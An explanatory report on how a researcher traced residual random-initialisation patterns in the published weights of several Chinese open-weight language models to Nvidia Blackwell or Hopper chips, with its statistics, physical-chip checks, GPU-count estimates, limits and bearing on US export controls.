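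Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. On a GPU, PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, divides this work among many threads (small programs that run in parallel). The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has.

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 threads share the work, the first thread's numbers go in positions 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40 threads, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81. Someone who works out the seed and the spacing can therefore tell how many threads there were.

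The numbers for real chips are much larger. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, its GB200 and GB300 have 152, and the H100, from the older Hopper generation, has 132. At 2,048 threads per core, the spacing is 303,104 positions on a B200, 311,296 on a GB200 and 270,336 on an H100. The H800 and H200 have as many cores as the H100, so the method can't distinguish between the three.

### Why traces survive training

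A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Some tokens never appear in the training data, and training may leave their rows unchanged. Most other weights change, but they can keep a faint resemblance to their starting values, which an analyst can detect by comparing enough of them.

*SeedPrints* (2025) finds that an untrained model's random weights make it favour some tokens over others, and that this bias remains measurable throughout training. Its method uses the bias to test whether one model descends from another. An investigator could use it to link an anonymous or stolen model to a known one, but not to identify the chips the model was trained on.

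### Searching six trillion combinations

DePue didn't know the seeds, so he searched for them. For each combination of a seed and a thread layout, he could calculate the starting values it would have produced and compare them with the published weights. He searched about six trillion combinations, enough to try all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds with about 1,400 layouts each.

He measured the matches in sigma, or standard deviations, where one sigma is the typical size of a random fluctuation. For a simple correlation *r* across *n* weights, the result in sigma is roughly

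*z* = *r* × √*n*

A correlation of 0.05 across 100 weights is only 0.5 sigma, which could easily be chance. The same correlation across a million weights is 50 sigma, so a resemblance too faint to detect in any single row can be conclusive when many rows are combined.

Someone who tries enough combinations will find some good matches by luck. A wrong guess reaches 7 sigma about once in 800 billion tries, so six trillion wrong guesses would produce about eight such matches. The chance that any of the six trillion would reach 8 sigma is about one in 270. Unemployment Labs puts the strongest match expected by chance at about 8 sigma, which this calculation suggests is slightly cautious.

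The strongest results for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that DePue reports is 20 sigma. The probability of a 20-sigma match by luck is about 2 × 10^-76, even after multiplying by six trillion to allow for all the attempts. DePue also tested the settings he had found on weights he had kept out of the search. A seed that matched by luck in the search would not be expected to match those weights as well.

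Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But a high sigma can't rule out a mistake in the analysis, or the possibility that another chip arranges the numbers the same way.

### Which models match

All four developers appear to have switched from Hopper to Blackwell between one model and the next.

| Developer | Last model matching only Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
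| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the 148-core chips, and the other four match the 152-core ones. The six models probably come from five training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with some extra training.

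DePue checked his method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the disclosure every time. If these were a random sample of models, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The sample is unlikely to be random, because few developers disclose their training hardware, as Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found in an analysis of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. DePue's sample includes at least one model with disclosed Blackwell chips, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, which the method correctly matched to 152 cores.

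The tests on physical chips are more convincing. DeepSeek used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, so DePue could run the same software with that seed on two chips and see which model's starting values each chip reproduced. The Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that had survived in V3, and a B300 couldn't. For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows exactly, another 16 were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. The H100 reproduced none of the rows. Kasanmascheff adds that changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

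DePue also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 of the surviving rows he tested from Kimi K3.

### The AMD alternative

The MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, can produce the same patterns. It normally has 304 active cores, but when DePue ran one with only 148 or 152 active, it arranged the numbers just as the Blackwell chips do.

He could rule this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Of 377 surviving values where the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't tell the two apart for the other five models, including Kimi K3, so the physical test on the GB200 doesn't show which company made K3's chips.

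DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those five, since the developer would have had to set up every chip in the same unusual way. This argument is stronger for 148 cores than for 152, because 152 is exactly half of 304 and could come from splitting each chip in two. AMD's chip also needs a US licence for export to China, so whether the developer used AMD makes little difference to the export-control question.

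### Starting a model and training it

The traces show which chips created the model's random starting values, but not which chips trained it. Creating those values takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does, so a developer could do it on a few Blackwell chips and train the model on something else.

DePue infers that Blackwell chips probably did the training too. This is reasonable because a developer would normally start a model on the cluster it is about to use, and moving a large run to a different kind of chip takes work. It also fits what American officials had alleged about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the Hugging Face analysis notes that journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek hasn't disclosed this. DePue's method can't distinguish a run that began on Blackwell and continued on Ascend from one that used Blackwell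 throughout.

The method can also miss Blackwell chips that a developer did use. DePue found only Hopper patterns in the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. This doesn't prove that those companies avoided Blackwell, because a developer that improves an old model inherits its starting values. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, mostly consists of weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Without that part, DePue would have found no sign of Blackwell, even if Moonshot had done all the later training on Blackwell chips.

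The weights also don't show where the chips were, because a B300 in Inner Mongolia produces the same numbers as one in Malaysia. DePue's analysis therefore supports the official's claim about the type of chip but not the claim about the data centre. It can't show whether DeepSeek bought, borrowed or rented the chips either.

Without this information, nobody can tell from the weights whether a company broke the law. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* notes that the developers may have used offshore data centres, as many Chinese companies do. Tom's Hardware considered such rentals legal in its 14 November article, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The US remote-access rule took effect five days later, too late to apply directly to any of these runs.

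### Estimating the number of chips

DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed. He used the two compute formulas from the first section, solved for the number of chips, and assumed a utilisation of 35%.

DeepSeek-V3 provides a check, because DeepSeek disclosed that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and each chip has a peak 16-bit speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, the run would take 2.65 million chip-hours. Finishing in six to eight weeks would take about 2,000 to 2,600 chips, close to the 2,000 to 2,500 that DePue reports. The disclosed 2,048 chips would take 54 days.

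The agreement depends on assuming the right duration. DePue assumes two to three months for most of the newer runs, and over that period the V3 calculation gives only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips. DeepSeek also did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic. The chip's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit, so assuming 35% utilisation of that peak would halve the estimate again. The method therefore gives roughly the right scale in this check, but an analyst who didn't know the duration could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

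| Model | Fewest Blackwell GPUs | Best estimate | Most Blackwell GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The best estimates run from about 500 to 3,000 GPUs, but the full ranges are wide. For V4-Flash, the highest figure is 18 times the lowest. All these numbers assume that the chips that started each model also trained it. The weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, so the estimates also rely on other sources. A developer that understated the amount of training data would make its cluster look smaller.

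The estimates seem to have changed between versions of the report. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs, but the best estimates in the table total between 6,600 and 9,250. Unemployment Labs puts the cost of the largest clusters at $150 million to $200 million each, based on about $70,000 per GPU, while Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* quotes $200 million to $300 million from the same report. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers say they aren't confident in their GPU counts.

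Even so, the estimates suggest that these were large runs. If DePue used the chips' 16-bit speed, as his V3 figures suggest, his estimate for Kimi K3 implies about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is slightly above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of 10^26. The best estimate for every model also exceeds 334 B200s, the number at which the US remote-access rule starts to require a licence.

### Checks by others

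Anyone can download the weights, so a sceptic can test DePue's claims without his cooperation, and the developers can't easily dispute where the evidence came from. But few people seem to have done so. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese article, reports DePue's statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, checked the results. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so a check by someone who doesn't would be more convincing.

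Soha also cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code covered only five sets of weights, leaving out V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers the scripts to reviewers on request, so DePue may have published only part of the material. Repeating the most important test would be cheap, since it needs only one rented B300 and the published weights of V4-Flash.

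Most of the criticism in press coverage is about what the findings imply, not whether the patterns are real. The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers in the sources it reviewed. To refute the analysis, a developer could publish its job logs and rental contracts, which would also provide the information about location and access that is missing from the weights.

### What the method can't reach

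The method works only if the developer publishes the weights or they leak. Most of the leading American developers keep their weights private, so outside analysts have nothing to examine. The same would be true of a model that a developer trained and used in secret.

This kind of analysis also comes too late to stop a training run. DePue published his about seven months after DeepSeek released the V4 models, and even on the day of release the model was already finished and anyone could copy it. The method would be more useful for enforcing a duty to declare training hardware. If a developer declared only Hopper chips but released a model with Blackwell starting values, it would have to explain the difference, and the regulator would know which records to request.

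DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with its developer Meituan's statement that it trained the model entirely on non-Nvidia chips. He also found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for unknown reasons. DeepSeek may have used different software or hardware, or training may have changed the surviving values.

The official who accused DeepSeek in February expected it to remove the technical indicators, but two months later DeepSeek released V4 with these patterns still in the weights. DeepSeek may not have known about the patterns, or the official may have meant other indicators. Developers now know about the patterns, so future models may not contain them. The absence of a Blackwell pattern will therefore be weak evidence about which hardware a model was trained on.
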